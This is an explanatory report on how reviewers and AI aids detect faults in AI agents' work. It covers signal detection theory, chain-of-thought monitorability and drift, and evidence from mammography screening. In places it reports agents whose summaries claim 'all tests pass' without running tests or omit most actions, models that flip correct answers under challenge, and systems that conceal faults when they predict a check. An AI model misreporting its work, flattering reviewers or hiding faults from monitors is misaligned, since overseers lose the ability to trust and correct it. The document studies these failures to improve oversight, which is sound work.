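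Sycophancy also undermines the common check of asking a system whether it is sure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models may have learned to treat a challenge as a sign that their answer was wrong, and so withdraw it even when the reviewer is mistaken. Suppose a model withdraws 60% of its wrong answers when challenged, and 50% of its right ones. A withdrawal then multiplies the odds that the answer was wrong by only 1.2, even though a reviewer may take it as an admission of error.

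Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, extend the argument to AI agents that carry out safety research. They expect training for human approval to concentrate an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Some of these mistakes may also be unlike human ones, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. They argue for these claims but do not test them experimentally. They also say that many of the errors current models make are still fairly easy to catch, but expect this to become harder as agents take on work that is harder to check.

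### Reasoning that drifts from readable language

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls models' written reasoning, or "chain of thought", a unique but fragile opportunity for oversight.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain one reason for the fragility. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only a correct final answer. Nothing in that reward depends on the words the model writes along the way, so the words can change without limit as long as the answers stay right. Training a model to imitate written examples does set a limit, because the examples hold its language in place. Sullivan and Koller measure drift as

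LD(π) = average over prompts x of D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, π is the model's distribution, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They prove that drift is potentially infinite when the reward depends only on the answer, and finite under imitation.

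Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that developers of the most advanced models therefore can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The theorem doesn't establish this, because its measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model therefore also drifts when it stops giving wrong answers that people sometimes give, however clearly it writes. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but reply that if a model kept people's faulty reasoning on a hard problem and still answered correctly, its words could no longer mean what they used to. But a model might also reason correctly in plain words, using an approach people hadn't thought of. The theorem also doesn't show how much a given cap would reduce performance.

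Sullivan and Koller cite a practical example from the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalising the mixing made the text more readable but the model less accurate. In Sullivan and Koller's own experiments, reasoning drifted when models had to learn a new kind of task, but not when training only drew out an ability they already had. Separate training runs that started from the same model also drifted in different ways, so one model may be unable to read another's reasoning even if both learned the same tasks.

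People find some of this reasoning hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed each group of 25 people one of four kinds of reasoning about the same five questions: raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards, or correct steps generated by a simple program. People rated the raw reasoning 3.46 out of 5 for whether they could follow each step without confusion, and the other kinds between 4.28 and 4.84. They also rated it as much more mentally demanding (4.65, against 2.31 to 2.92). Yet when the researchers trained four smaller models on each kind of reasoning, the raw reasoning led to the highest accuracy for three of the four. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy would have little reason to choose the more readable kinds.

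These are opinions about clarity, and the participants didn't have to find errors. Radiologists' opinions of their scans were a poor guide to what they could detect in them. A summary might score well because it leaves out the confusing step where the model went wrong.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tests usefulness more directly, though its readers are weaker AI models. The researchers collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They showed a weak model progressively longer openings of each piece and recorded how often it reached the right answer. If the reasoning sets out every necessary step, even a weak reader should be able to follow it.

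More accurate models tended to score slightly lower on this measure, with a correlation of −0.39 that barely changed after allowing for length. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh of the 12. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate and came first. Shorter reasoning was not reliably more useful. The three models with the most useful reasoning also wrote the longest reasoning, and a concise model may skip steps that a weaker reader needs. The measure helped predict how well weak monitors could verify mathematics and logic, but was less helpful for questions that depended on facts. It used only problems that the models had solved correctly, so it doesn't measure how well a reader would spot a wrong step.

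Longer reasoning may help automated monitors while making errors harder for people to find. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, but a monitoring program processes every line. In Chen, Sritharan and colleagues' *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), nine experienced users of reasoning models looked for errors in an example of a model's reasoning. Many found it too long and repetitive to keep in mind, and several couldn't connect premises to conclusions once the model had started correcting itself.

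A model's written reasoning can also stay readable but become less useful if the model no longer needs to write down the important parts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how far they can control the form of that reasoning. Better base models and some design changes improved problem-solving without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control over its form. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

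### What agents leave out of their own reports

Most people who delegate a task to an agent read its final message but never its reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares these messages with logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. The logs are a separate record because the software that runs the agent writes an entry whenever the agent uses a tool.

The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log from the report alone, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A report has to leave some actions out to be useful. But when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the report had omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than other reports did. A reviewer therefore learns almost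 nothing about whether the work is sound from how much a report leaves out.

Also, the further an agent strayed from its original plan, the more the sequence of steps in its report resembled that plan (a correlation of 0.55). When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to follow the log. The researchers don't infer any intent to mislead, and a habit of writing tidy summaries could produce the same pattern. Either way, a reviewer who compares the report with the plan would find the best agreement in some of the cases where the agent had departed from the plan.

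About a third of the claims in reports were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass". In one session, the agent made that claim after searching test files but running no tests. In another, it claimed to have sent its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no command to send them. Both errors may well have been unintentional.

The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. A language model given the same task found support for 66. The model correctly flagged 26 of the 63 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 7 of the 36 supported ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.64 (poor discrimination) and a c of about 0.54 (a bias towards accepting claims). The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of verdict, so these figures don't estimate how often reports are wrong or how the model would perform on a random sample. All the sessions were coding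 sessions, and 83% used Claude Code.

### Deliberate concealment

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

If an AI system conceals its faults, the detection-theory curve for faulty work may depend on the reviewer. With ordinary degradation, an organisation can estimate d′ from cases with known answers and expect roughly the same value in similar work. If a system behaves differently when it predicts a check, the estimate may apply only to the test. Faults that experimenters plant may also be easier to see than faults a system conceals. Lowering the threshold for flagging work wouldn't help much, because a well-concealed fault looks no more suspicious than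 sound work, and nearly all the extra flags would be false alarms.

A method that detects concealment may not detect errors shaped by training for approval. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. In earlier research, a probe had almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them on cue. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on wrong programs from a model they had trained to pass simple tests. Perhaps that model had nothing to conceal, and its errors were of a kind that people miss. An organisation that tests its monitoring only on deliberately sabotaged models could therefore overestimate how well it catches ordinary mistakes.

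### When an unreadable record is itself evidence

A reviewer who can't read a record still knows that it is unreadable, and this can be informative. Suppose 1% of runs are faulty, and that 30% of faulty runs and 10% of sound ones leave an unreadable record. Bayes' rule gives

P(fault | unreadable) = (0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.029

so the chance of a fault rises from 1% to about 3%. Among 10,000 runs, 1,020 would be unreadable and 30 of those would be faulty. Flagging all of them would be worthwhile if a miss were at least 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Used alone, unreadability is a weak detector, with a d′ of 0.76, but it costs nothing to notice.

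Its value depends on the ratio of the two percentages, so it changes if the system's behaviour changes. The table uses a base rate of 1% throughout.

| Faulty runs that are unreadable | Sound runs that are unreadable | Chance of a fault in an unreadable run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 23% |
| 30% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

When every run is unreadable, the reviewer learns nothing from seeing that a particular run is unreadable, and has only the base rate to go on. They also lose the information in the records. A company that kept flagging every unreadable run would have to investigate all 10,000, and would probably drop the rule. A gradual change could easily go unnoticed, because each new version of the agent would look only a little worse than the last.

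In the last row, faulty runs are unreadable less often than sound ones, so an unreadable record is weak evidence that the run was sound. A system that hid its faults behind clear prose could produce this result. So could a system that writes clearly about easy tasks it does carelessly and obscurely about hard problems it solves.

Task difficulty can also mislead a reviewer in the other direction. If drift comes mainly from training on new kinds of task, hard tasks may produce both more unreadable reasoning and more faults. Unreadable runs would then be faulty more often overall, even if readability made no difference among equally hard tasks. A reviewer who had already allowed for a task's difficulty would count it twice by also treating unreadable reasoning as a warning. A company could avoid this by estimating the two percentages separately for each kind of task, using runs with known outcomes,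 and repeating the estimates whenever the agent changes.

Based on the top row, developers could take a more active approach and try to make sound runs readable. If they succeed 99% of the time, an unreadable run becomes a serious warning. But if they do this by rewarding text that reviewers find readable, they are again training for reviewers' approval, and the text may become clearer without becoming more accurate.

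### How suspicious people are of withheld information

Economists have a theory of what people should infer from silence. Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, on a scale from 1 to 5, and can either prove it or say nothing. Sellers with a 5 will reveal it. Buyers should then assume that silence means 4 or less, with an average of 2.5 if all four scores are equally common, so sellers with a 4 or a 3 do better to reveal theirs too. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 also reveal theirs. Only sellers with a 1 then have any reason to stay silent, so a sensible buyer treats silence as a sign of low quality.

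Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested how people interpret withheld information in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, one player saw a secret number and chose whether to report it truthfully or withhold it. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the informed player earned more for a high one. Informed players reported high numbers and often withheld lower ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough when they received no report, and guessed too high. The players who withheld numbers had largely expected this. Guessers who didn't get repeated feedback continued to be too trusting.

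Reviewers of AI output seldom get such feedback either. Their task is also harder, because the guessers knew that the other player was withholding something, whereas gaps in a log may not be visible. An organisation that labels the gaps could also state how often runs with gaps have turned out to be faulty.

The comparison has limits, because the informed players chose what to withhold and gained from doing so. An agent whose report mentions one action in eleven may not have chosen what to leave out, and since it omits nearly every step, a reviewer can infer little from any one omission. The game more closely resembles a company deciding which logs to give an outside auditor. For instance, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* had to leave out the leading proprietary models because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. An auditor shouldn't treat such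 a summary as the full record, but shouldn't conclude that the full reasoning is damning either, since a company may have commercial reasons to withhold it.

### Records that don't depend on the agent's account

One reply is that reviewers needn't rely on what an agent writes about itself. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The system's reasoning is only one kind of evidence. In the invoice case, a reviewer could open report.csv and see the raw rows, whatever the agent had said about it. Software outside the agent's control could record which files the agent read, what it sent and to whom.

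Such a record would settle many of the claims in agents' reports. If the log contains no command that runs tests, the claim that all tests pass has no support. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* suggests linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. The reviewer could then see which claims lack support without searching all 59 entries.

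Action logs don't show why the agent acted. Reading a customer's file may be a normal step in one task and a violation in another, but the log entry looks the same. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, in practical settings, monitors that read the agent's reasoning outperform monitors that see only its actions. If the reasoning becomes less readable, action logs won't fully replace it.

A log can also record a command without its effect, for example by listing a script's name but not what the script did to the user's files. Recording effects requires comparing files, accounts and messages before and after the run, which can miss effects that happen on other people's systems or appear much later. A complete record is also longer, so the reviewer has more information to combine. If software combines it, the reviewer depends on that software's hit rate, and the approval experiment by Hossain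 and colleagues showed how far that rate can drop when some records are missing.

Reviewers who don't rely on an agent's account of its work can still be misled if training has shaped the work itself. In a study by Wen and colleagues, students judging programs had the full code, could run it as often as they liked within ten minutes, and saw its real output. They still approved nearly half of the wrong programs from the trained model, because those programs failed only on inputs the students hadn't thought to try.

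## Second readers, AI flags and the option to say "cannot tell"

An organisation that can't improve the evidence can still add another judgement. A second person can read the same log, an AI system can mark suspicious items, or an unsure reviewer can pass an item on. Any of these can shift the threshold at which the organisation acts, but they help it tell good outputs from bad ones only if the new judge notices something the first one missed.

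### Two readers and the evidence they share

Suppose two readers each flag 70% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. If the organisation acts on a single flag, a faulty item gets through only when both readers miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. The organisation then catches 91% of faulty items but also acts on 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of sound ones. If it acts only when both readers flag an item, it catches 49% of faulty items and acts on 1% of sound ones.

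Now suppose the log omits the decisive step in a quarter of the faulty items. Those items look like sound work, so each reader flags only 10% of them. If each reader flags 90% of the other faulty items, each still catches 70% overall, so testing either reader alone would give the same result as before.

| | Faults flagged | Sound work flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
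| Either flags, independent errors | 91% | 19% | 2.22 | −0.23 |
| Both flag, independent errors | 49% | 1% | 2.30 | 1.18 |
| Either flags, shared missing evidence | 79% | 19% | 1.68 | 0.04 |
| Both flag, shared missing evidence | 61% | 1% | 2.61 | 1.02 |

When the readers' errors are independent, d′ improves under both rules, and the choice of rule mainly sets the threshold. When the readers are both missing the same evidence, adding a second reader under the "either" rule catches 9 more of every 100 faults, compared with 21 more when errors are independent, and adds the same number of false alarms. If 5% of items are faulty, the second reader is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 8 times when errors are independent. A single reader who flagged more freely, with the same 19% false-alarm rate as the pair, would catch 76% of faults, only three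 points fewer than the pair.

Shared misses do less damage under the "both" rule, because the readers agree about the visible faults. That rule suffers when readers share false alarms instead, for example because a sound log reads strangely to everyone. (The d′ values in the last two rows pool visible and hidden faults, so they are only a rough guide.)

Both rules also discard information about how suspicious an item looked. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe an ideal alternative in which two independent judges share how strong they each find the evidence and give more weight to the better judge. Their joint d′ is √(d′₁² + d′₂²), or 2.55 for these two readers.

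Real judges' errors are rarely independent. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including agents' plans and possibly deceptive answers. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and an AI model, and at 0.60 between two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 comments from reviews of scientific papers. The AI reviewers' comments overlapped with each other far more than the human reviewers' did. Adding a person to an AI monitor may therefore catch more new faults than adding another AI monitor.

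### Double reading compared with planted targets

Breast Screen Victoria, in Australia, has two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decide when they disagree. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether the second reader's time would be better spent on extra images that always contained a target. Under this protocol, one person searched each image and also saw many of the extra images, with feedback on those. The extra images raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%.

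The participants were young adults, not radiologists. In one experiment they looked for a letter T in visual noise, and in the other for fuzzy discs that resembled tumours. In both, the planted targets probably increased hits and false alarms. With the discs, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. The odds that people had become more willing to flag were about 11 to 1 in each experiment. The odds that d′ had improved were only about 3 to 1 with the letters, and slightly worse than even with the discs.

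Only seven pairs of people did the double reading, and the two methods differed in how they confirmed a flag. When one of the paired readers flagged an image, a single reviewer had to agree. In the planted-target version, a flag stood if either of two reviewers agreed, which would raise both hits and false alarms even if the first reader's judgements hadn't changed.

Evidence on double reading is mixed. The paper cites earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues in which a second searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the first. Kunar cites a more favourable study of mammograms. Pairs who read together in the same room were better at telling cancers from normal tissue, while pairs who read separately found more cancers because they were more willing to report them.

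### Why flagged and unflagged items need different thresholds

An AI flag changes the chance that an item is faulty before the reviewer has read it. In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed that a person with an automated aid should therefore use two thresholds, one for flagged items and one for unflagged items. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* uses the usual formula for the ideal criterion, but replaces the overall base rate with the share of faults in each group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are faulty and both kinds of error are equally bad. The reviewer's d′ is 2, the aid flags 80% of faults and 10% of sound items, and the reviewer's errors are independent of the aid's.

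| | Items | Share that are faulty | Ideal c | Faults the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1,000 | 10% | 1.10 | 46% |
| Aid flags the item | 170 | 47% | 0.06 | 83% |
| Aid does not flag it | 830 | 2.4% | 1.85 | 20% |

Overall, the ideal reviewer catches 70% of faults with the aid and 46% without it, and the false-alarm rate stays below 2%. But of the 20 faults that the aid misses, they catch only 4, compared with 9 without it. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, they catch 60% of those faults with the aid and 84% without it. Even when people use an aid perfectly, it therefore makes them worse at finding the faults it misses. An organisation that checks its reviewers only on flagged items won't detect this loss.

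People move their threshold in the right direction, but not far enough. In three experiments, Bartlett and McCarley asked 108 people whether images contained more orange or more blue dots. An aid gave its answer first, and people knew it was right 93% of the time. Their threshold shifted by about 1.3 between the aid's two answers, roughly half the ideal shift. The aid raised their sensitivity (d′) by about 0.5, but they would generally have done better by copying its answer every time. Telling people how strong the aid's evidence was did not help.

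*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 127 people. Participants fell furthest short of ideal performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when the aid could have helped them most. Both experiments used simple tasks, and the participants in Bartlett and McCarley's knew exactly how accurate the aid was. Reviewers of agent logs may not know how reliable an AI flag is, so they may also trust it too much.

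### Prompts for rare cancers

Kunar tested what happens when an aid fails. The participants had no medical training but had learned to recognise cancers in mammograms. A tenth of the images contained a cancer. The aid, a red box, marked the cancer in 60% of these, marked the wrong place in 20% and was absent from the other 20%. A box also appeared on a quarter of the healthy images.

People missed most cancers when there was no box. Kunar interprets this as over-reliance on the prompts, but an ideal reader would also miss more cancers without a box, to some extent. An image without a box had only a 2.9% chance of containing a cancer, compared with 10% for images in general, so it made sense to demand more evidence before reporting one. Over-reliance would mean demanding more evidence than this lower chance justified.

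People also missed fewer cancers when they judged the image first and then saw the box (21%) than when the box appeared with the image (29%). False alarms did not differ significantly. When the box was in the right place, however, people missed more cancers if they saw it later (11% against 6%). The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. People had to say only whether there was a cancer, not where, so someone who trusted a misplaced box counted as having found the cancer. This may have exaggerated the benefit, although misplaced trust should also have raised false alarms on healthy images with boxes, and they did not measurably rise.

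Optional prompts worked less well. People chose to see them on only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the prompts appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). Reading the image first may also have a drawback. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who expected to see prompts afterwards looked at less of the image on their first pass.

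### The Swedish mammography trial

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave the examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. This reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

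*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and that the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without it, with the same threshold k. This is strong evidence that the whole procedure discriminated better, but the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of giving risky cases a second reader.

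The percentages count only known cancers, which are those found at screening and "interval" cancers, diagnosed within about two years of a clear result. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the detection rates, these counts imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Screening with AI therefore found nearly 80 more cancers, but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. The group screened without AI probably had dozens of similar cancers that were still undiscovered after two years. If so, 73.8% overstates how well standard reading detects cancer, although finding some of the slower-growing ones early may bring little benefit. A company that counts only the agent faults it eventually discovers will likewise overestimate the share its reviewers catch.

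### Advice or an independent vote

An AI's judgement can also count without the reviewer seeing it. *Beyond AI advice* compares giving people AI advice with a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. This amounts to a majority vote of three in which the third judge votes only if the first two disagree.

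The researchers simulated the method by recombining more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and misleading headlines. The method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by 4.5 percentage points on average. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time.

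Separate judgements did worse than advice when the AI was wrong. People given wrong advice that contradicted their own answer rejected it 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI often seem to mislead people too, so the votes weren't fully independent. Separate judgements were about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, advice would be more accurate where the AI was right in fewer than about 53% of cases. Separate judgements also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of their advantage comes from extra human work.

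Shi and colleagues' results suggest that advice can also make people less useful as a check on AI. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the majority answer of three unaided people was right 36.7% of the time. When people first saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, this fell to 20.6%. On questions that Sonnet got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy barely changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it), so an organisation that tracked only overall accuracy wouldn't notice that people were correcting fewer of the AI's errors.

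In one set of tasks, people judged whether an agent's plan was safe. They recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with two kinds of AI help. They were more accurate on safe plans with help, so at least part of the change looks like a shift towards approving plans. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so something other than the help may explain some of the difference.

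### What AI critics add

An AI critic gives reviewers specific objections to check instead of a verdict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test at OpenAI of CriticGPT, a model trained to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code, then compared the model's critiques with those of other programmers from the same pool. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the programmers who wrote critiques, who spent about 50 minutes on each one.

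CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. When McAleese and colleagues made it write longer critiques, it caught more real bugs but also invented more and made more trivial complaints, much as lowering a threshold raises both hits and false alarms. Programmers who started from its critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. This resembles the "both" rule, which removes false alarms but can't recover a bug the critic missed.

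The main test sets contained only code with known bugs, so they don't show how often a critic would lead people to reject sound code. The bugs were also unusual, because the programmers who inserted them tried to choose ones that an AI critic sometimes missed.

Newer AI critics find more problems, but they may also make reviewers' judgements more alike. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, AI reviewers raised valid criticisms that human reviewers had missed. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a test in which four people rated a research paper using the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, the closer agreement could easily be chance. If the effect is real, it wouldn't mean that the ratings were more accurate, because all four people had started from the same list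 of problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that reviewers who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences written by an AI. They relied too much on another AI when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Seeing only search results and quoted evidence improved their accuracy without causing over-reliance. The benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and some of the more leading kinds of help then made them less accurate.

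### When "cannot tell" beats a guess

A reviewer with poor evidence may do better to pass an item on than to guess. Let q be the chance that the item is faulty, given the evidence. Let M be the harm of a miss, A the harm of a false alarm, and R the harm of passing the item on, including the delay and any mistakes the next person makes. Approving does qM of harm on average, flagging does (1 − q)A, and passing the item on does R. Passing it on is therefore best when

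R/M < q < 1 − R/A

This range exists only if R is less than MA/(M + A). If both errors are equally harmful, passing an item on must do less than half the harm of either one.

Suppose a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and passing an item on does 0.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. The reviewer should then approve when the chance of a fault is below 3.3%, flag when it is above 70%, and otherwise pass the item on. The table uses the earlier example of 100 faulty items in 1,000, again with one false alarm as the unit of harm.

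| | Items passed on | Harm if the reviewer must decide | Harm if they can pass items on |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2 | 36% | 286 | 165 |
| d′ = 1 | 77% | 555 | 273 |
| d′ = 0.5 | 98% | 722 | 299 |

Reviewers should pass on more items to the next person when the evidence is weaker. But passing on all 1,000 items unread would do 300 units of harm, and at d′ = 0.5 the reviewer's own reading barely reduces that harm. A very high rate of "cannot tell" suggests that the organisation should improve the evidence or send items straight to the next person.

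People may not say "cannot tell" when they should, as happened with the discordant gratings. The programmers in McAleese and colleagues' study could decline tasks, but they declined only 4% of them, usually because the task was broken or not in English.

Fingerprint examiners have a similar option. They can report a comparison as "inconclusive" if a print is too smudged or incomplete to judge. An examiner's apparent accuracy depends on how these answers are counted. Suppose an examiner compares 100 pairs of prints that do match, and reports 60 matches, 5 non-matches and 35 inconclusive results. The error rate is 5% of all comparisons, 7.7% of those with a definite answer, or 40% if inconclusive answers count as errors. Jain and colleagues used the last and harshest method, scoring "Can't confidently assess" as wrong. These rates can't be used to tell whether the prints in the 35 inconclusive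 comparisons were too poor to judge. Finding out would require comparing examiners on the same prints, or having experts rate the quality of each print separately.

### Who decides next

If the next person has the same evidence and no greater skill, answering "cannot tell" only moves the problem to them. They face the same q, so their best guess does as much harm as the first reviewer's would have done, and the delay adds to it. To do better in the invoice case, a manager would need to open report.csv or ask the agent's user what they intended.

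Jain and colleagues' experiment shows that handing uncertain cases to another judge can work when that judge has different strengths. Their AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while the majority answer of several people was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% if they also saw the evidence the AI had found. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same sentences to find the confidence cut-off that worked best.

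Such a handover depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, calculate that a less accurate AI can sometimes help people more than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and an experiment with 110 people supported this. Shi and colleagues found less benefit on safety tasks. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But automatic rules for choosing between people and AI averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and types of help.

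The next person also needs to know why an item has reached them. In the example with d′ = 1, about 12% of the items passed on are faulty, and with d′ = 2 about 18% are, compared with 10% of all items. Someone who assumes the first reviewer has already removed the faulty ones would set their threshold too high, as people may have done in Yan's experiment with filtered requests. The organisation must also decide what the agent does while it waits, because "cannot tell" has the same effect as approval if the agent continues until someone objects.

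## How to test reviewers of AI behaviour with a reader study

An organisation that adds a second reader, an AI flag or a new display needs to know whether its reviewers now catch more faults, and whether they judge better or just flag more. Makers of software that marks suspicious areas in medical images face a similar problem, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published guidance on testing such software since 2012. The current version, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), is largely a guide to running reader studies. It isn't binding and doesn't cover agent logs, but most of the mistakes it warns against are just as easy to make with logs.

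### The same runs with different evidence

The experimenter needs recorded agent runs, so that every reviewer judges the same work, and should vary only what reviewers see of it. Chen and colleagues did this with their AI overseers. They kept the request, the content and order of the customer reviews, and the recommendation the same, and changed only the trace and the labels.

Each faulty run needs a twin, a run in which the agent does the same task properly. In the invoice case, the twin would put only summary totals in report.csv. Without twins, reviewers might notice that tasks with outside recipients tend to be faulty, and flag those runs without finding the fault. No reviewer should see both a faulty run and its twin, because comparing them would reveal the fault.

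Suppose a company wants to compare full logs with summaries, both when half the runs are faulty and when a tenth are. It could prepare 80 twin pairs, divide them into four sets of 20, and give each reviewer a different set in each of four batches.

| Evidence shown | Faulty runs | Sound runs from other pairs | Extra sound runs | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Full log | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10% |
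| Summary | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Summary | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10% |

Eight groups of reviewers would rotate through the sets and the two versions of each pair, so that every run appears equally often in every kind of batch. The extra sound runs only lower the base rate, and the main analysis leaves them out. They take up most of the reviewing time, since they make up 160 of the 240 runs that each reviewer judges. At 39 seconds a run, the median for full logs in the approval study, each reviewer would need 2.6 hours for the whole test. If each log took ten minutes, the test would take each reviewer 40 hours.

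The FDA describes an alternative in which every reader judges every case under every condition, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. It recommends at least four weeks between two readings of the same case, so that readers forget it. Half the cases should start in each condition, so that differences between sessions cancel out. A run in which an agent leaked a client's invoices may be easier to remember than a mammogram, so showing each run to a reviewer only once is safer if the company has enough reviewers.

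Before each batch, reviewers should learn the true base rate and how heavily each kind of error counts. The study needs at least two base rates to show whether reviewers allow for weaker evidence. If both kinds of error count equally, moving from a 50% to a 10% base rate should raise an ideal reviewer's c by 1.1 when d′ is 2, and by 2.2 when d′ is 1. So if summaries halve d′ but reviewers' c rises by the same amount with summaries as with full logs, they aren't allowing for the weaker evidence.

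The reviewer flags or approves each run, then states the probability that it contains a fault. The FDA gives this order as an example, and advises calculating hit and false-alarm rates from the decision itself, not from a cut-off that the experimenter applies to the ratings. Reviewers should also name the fault they found, as the AI overseers did, because someone who flags the invoice request over a harmless calendar entry has not found the leak. The experimenter should decide beforehand what counts as naming the fault, and let reviewers practise on runs that aren't in the test.

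### Establishing which runs are faulty

Experimenters who plant faults in some runs still have to check the others, because the agent may have made mistakes of its own. Suppose reviewers flag 70% of faulty runs and 10% of sound ones. If 5% of the supposedly sound runs contain an unnoticed fault, the measured false-alarm rate will be 13% instead of the true 10%.

The FDA advises that the people who establish the correct answer for each case should not also be readers in the test, and that the company should explain how it resolved disagreements among those people. It also warns that verifying only some cases can bias the results. For example, a company that investigates only the AI runs its reviewers flag will not find the problems they missed.

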